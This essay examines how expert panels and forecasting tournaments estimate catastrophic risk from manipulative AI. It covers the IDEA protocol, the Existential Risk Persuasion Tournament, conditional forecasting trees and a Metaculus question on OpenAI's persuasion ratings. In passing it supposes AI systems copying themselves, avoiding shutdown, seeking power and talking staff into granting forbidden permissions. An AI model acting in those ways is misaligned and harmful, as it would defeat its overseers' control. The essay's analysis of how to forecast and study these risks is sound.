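The IDEA protocol can work without calibration questions. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and the method is a variant of Delphi, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Ecologists used it for *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers how well African plants and animals survive under different land uses. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to rank emerging issues in biology. The steps are:

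1. **Investigate.** The organisers explain the task and give everyone the same instructions. Each expert looks into the questions and privately submits a first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their reasoning and clear up terms they had understood differently. Nobody asks them to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately submits a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for example by averaging them.

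The estimates stay anonymous in both rounds, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without embarrassment. The protocol has a fairly good record. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that it did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it helped groups predict which research findings other scientists could reproduce.

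In that last task, however, the experts could read the original paper and discuss how transparent and robust its findings were. Experts on manipulative superintelligence can't examine the system, and most of them have read the same few experiments on current chatbots. Averaging their estimates reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that 20 experts are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because everyone relies on the same evidence, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, and doubling the size of the panel would barely reduce that error.

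### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Nobody seems to have asked a large panel to forecast the harm from a manipulative superintelligence. The closest forecasts cover AI disasters of every kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022 with 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records on short-range forecasting questions. The table gives the median answers on AI.

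| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful thought, but it also rewards forecasters for sharing the same mistake. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction a median probability of 0.088%. People who are good at this kind of prediction also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over 80 years.

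The choice of participants and the background reading may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, so some people may have started from that figure and adjusted it too little. Participants later complained online about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

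Much of the superforecasters' optimism seems to have come from doubt that very capable AI would arrive soon. When the organisers asked them to suppose that it would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. Anyone who uses the 0.38% estimate today is therefore also adopting a view of AI progress that predates ChatGPT.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether a long discussion would bring the two groups closer together, as it should if they disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. For this study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31.

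The concerned and sceptical groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The two groups also agreed on more than these numbers show. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in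 2450, and the median member of the concerned group in 2045.

The remaining disagreement resembles the earlier one over reference classes. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many animal species that died out after the arrival of humans, who were more intelligent. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

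Combining the two answers gives a result that depends on the method, since the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.5%. Neither represents what experts in general believe, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement.

For some decisions, though, the lower figure is high enough to justify action. The $20 billion safeguard in the earlier example was worth buying if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 1 in 15,000. If we ignore the difference in time periods, the sceptics' 0.12% would pass that threshold as long as manipulation accounted for at least about 6% of the risk, but neither group estimated that share.

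### Searching for early warning signs

A forecast about 2100 would be more useful if people could say what they expected to see before then. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their view of the distant risk. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants' forecasts implied that one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

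In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event in the next few years that was reasonably likely and would change that estimate. They then supposed that the event had happened and named a later one, and so on. The result is a tree in which each branch ends in a revised probability of extinction.

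The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and measured how informative the most promising ones were. A question is informative if its answer might change the forecast a lot and if both answers are reasonably likely. Suppose a forecaster sees a 1% chance of a catastrophe from AI manipulation by 2050. She also sees a 10% chance that, by 2028, a realistic exercise will show an AI talking trained and forewarned staff into granting a forbidden permission. If that happened, she would raise her 1% to 5%. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 0.56% if it doesn't happen, because the two results have to average out to her present belief:

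**0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% = 1%**

McCaslin and colleagues express a question's value as the share of the uncertainty about the final outcome that its answer would remove on average. In this invented example, the share is about 9%. If the forecaster gave the exercise only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, the share would be less than 0.1%, even though a success would alarm her just as much.

Eight sceptical superforecasters rated the real questions. The table compares three of those questions with the best-rated question the researchers took from forecasting websites.

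| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, housing or the internet (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| A developer has to disable an AI, at a cost of over $5 million, after it seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| Best question from existing websites | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from the websites. That result depends on very few people, and a high score often came from one rater with a strong opinion. The raters were also predicting how they would react to future news, and nobody will know whether they were right until the questions start to resolve.

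The question about disabling a power-seeking AI lists manipulating people as only one of several behaviours that would count, alongside hacking and seizing weapons. A tree built for manipulation would need more specific questions and separate branches for mass persuasion and for persuading a few officials.

### A forecast that depended on a scorecard

One public forecast was about AI persuasion itself. Metaculus, a website where people submit and update probabilities, asked in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a model that scored "High" or above on persuasion before the company added safeguards. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the starting point was the "Medium" score OpenAI had given its model o1-preview.

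The answers varied widely. Eleven forecasters gave 52% on an early copy of the question (Metaculus, 2024), and ten forecasters in a Harvard student group gave 41% in February 2025 (Metaculus, 2025). The forecast was 15% on the version contributed by the organisers of a large survey. The median answer from the 421 forecasters in the survey itself was 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses that survey.

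OpenAI then dropped the persuasion category, so the survey's organisers had to record the result as "not applicable". OpenAI kept scoring model autonomy, so they could settle the matching question on that category, and the answer was yes.

The question depended on both how persuasive the models became and whether OpenAI kept measuring their persuasiveness. Two people could therefore both answer 15% even if one thought a High score was twice as likely as the other did. The first might see a 15% chance of a High score and be sure that OpenAI would keep reporting scores, while the second might see a 30% chance of a High score but only a 50% chance that OpenAI would still be reporting one. If the forecast falls over time, readers can't tell whether forecasters have become less worried about persuasion or have heard that the scorecard is ending.

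A better question would use a measurement that doesn't depend on the company, such as the effect in a published experiment with a fixed design, and would specify who will run the experiment if the original team stops. Asking separately about the AI's ability to manipulate and about whether the developer will report it would also help, because a developer's decision to stop testing is itself informative.

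### How accurate the experts have been

The same survey is one of the few checks on short-range forecasts about AI. The participants made their predictions around the end of 2024.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
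| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted AI performance on most tests of ability reasonably well, but were much worse at predicting real-world outcomes. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that they had better data on test scores than on real-world effects. That is a bad sign for estimates of harm from manipulation, because that harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

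These participants were more optimistic about the speed of AI progress than most people, and they still underestimated revenue by almost half. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters in its 2022 tournament may have made a similar mistake. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost around $60 million by outside estimates. However, early results will tend to count against the sceptics first, whoever is right in the end, because forecasts of slow progress can be proved wrong within a year or two, while a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be proved wrong until then.

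In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that people who work in politics did barely better than chance at picking the more persuasive messages. This may be because campaigns seldom give them clear feedback. A candidate wins or loses for many reasons, so a consultant can spend a career choosing slogans without learning which ones worked. The dozen specialists who estimated how much of a video's effect survives on YouTube also lacked clear feedback.

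These errors could push an estimate of harm in opposite directions. Experts on AI may expect a powerful system later than it arrives, which makes *P* too low for any given period. Experts on campaigns tend to overestimate how much messages change minds, which makes *e* too high. Correcting only one of these errors could make the estimate worse.

There is almost no record of how accurate forecasts are over longer periods. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved fairly quickly. Their experience of judging wars and governments is relevant to AI manipulation, because society's response matters as much as the technology. But that experience doesn't show that they can predict an unprecedented event decades in advance, and AI specialists have no better record.

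### When asking experts adds information

Experts add information when they know something relevant that the data leave out. Colson and colleagues report that resistance of the bacterium *E. coli* to carbapenems, an important group of antibiotics, had never exceeded 1% in Britain. Statistical models that extended the past trend gave 90% ranges that stayed below 1% through 2026. The experts thought resistance was at least as likely as not to pass 1% by then, because doctors were using more carbapenems. Low past rates, like a record of harmless conversations with chatbots, are a poor guide if conditions are changing.

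Several parts of the manipulation estimate suit this approach. Fraud investigators have seen how quickly staff report a strange request, and bank employees know how many people must approve a large transfer. Engineers at an AI company know who can loosen a model's restrictions and whether anyone would notice. These experts can explain their answers, and an exercise or audit could check some of those answers. An analyst could also use the results of past exercises as calibration questions and give less weight to anyone who was badly overconfident.

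The same people have no comparable experience of a superintelligence that has spent a year gaining their trust. The eight researchers whom Levy and colleagues surveyed disagreed sharply, mainly about how effective AI persuasion would be. A larger panel would measure that disagreement more precisely but wouldn't show who was right, whereas experiments with long conversations might.

Sensitivity to wording is another sign that a survey is recording opinion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that the institute's wording needs particular scrutiny because it presents survey answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. In earlier work by the institute, changing the form of the question moved the public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Wording may affect specialists' answers less, and an organiser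 can easily test this by giving two halves of a panel different versions of the same question. If the answers differ by a factor of ten, the average of either half is a poor input for a model.
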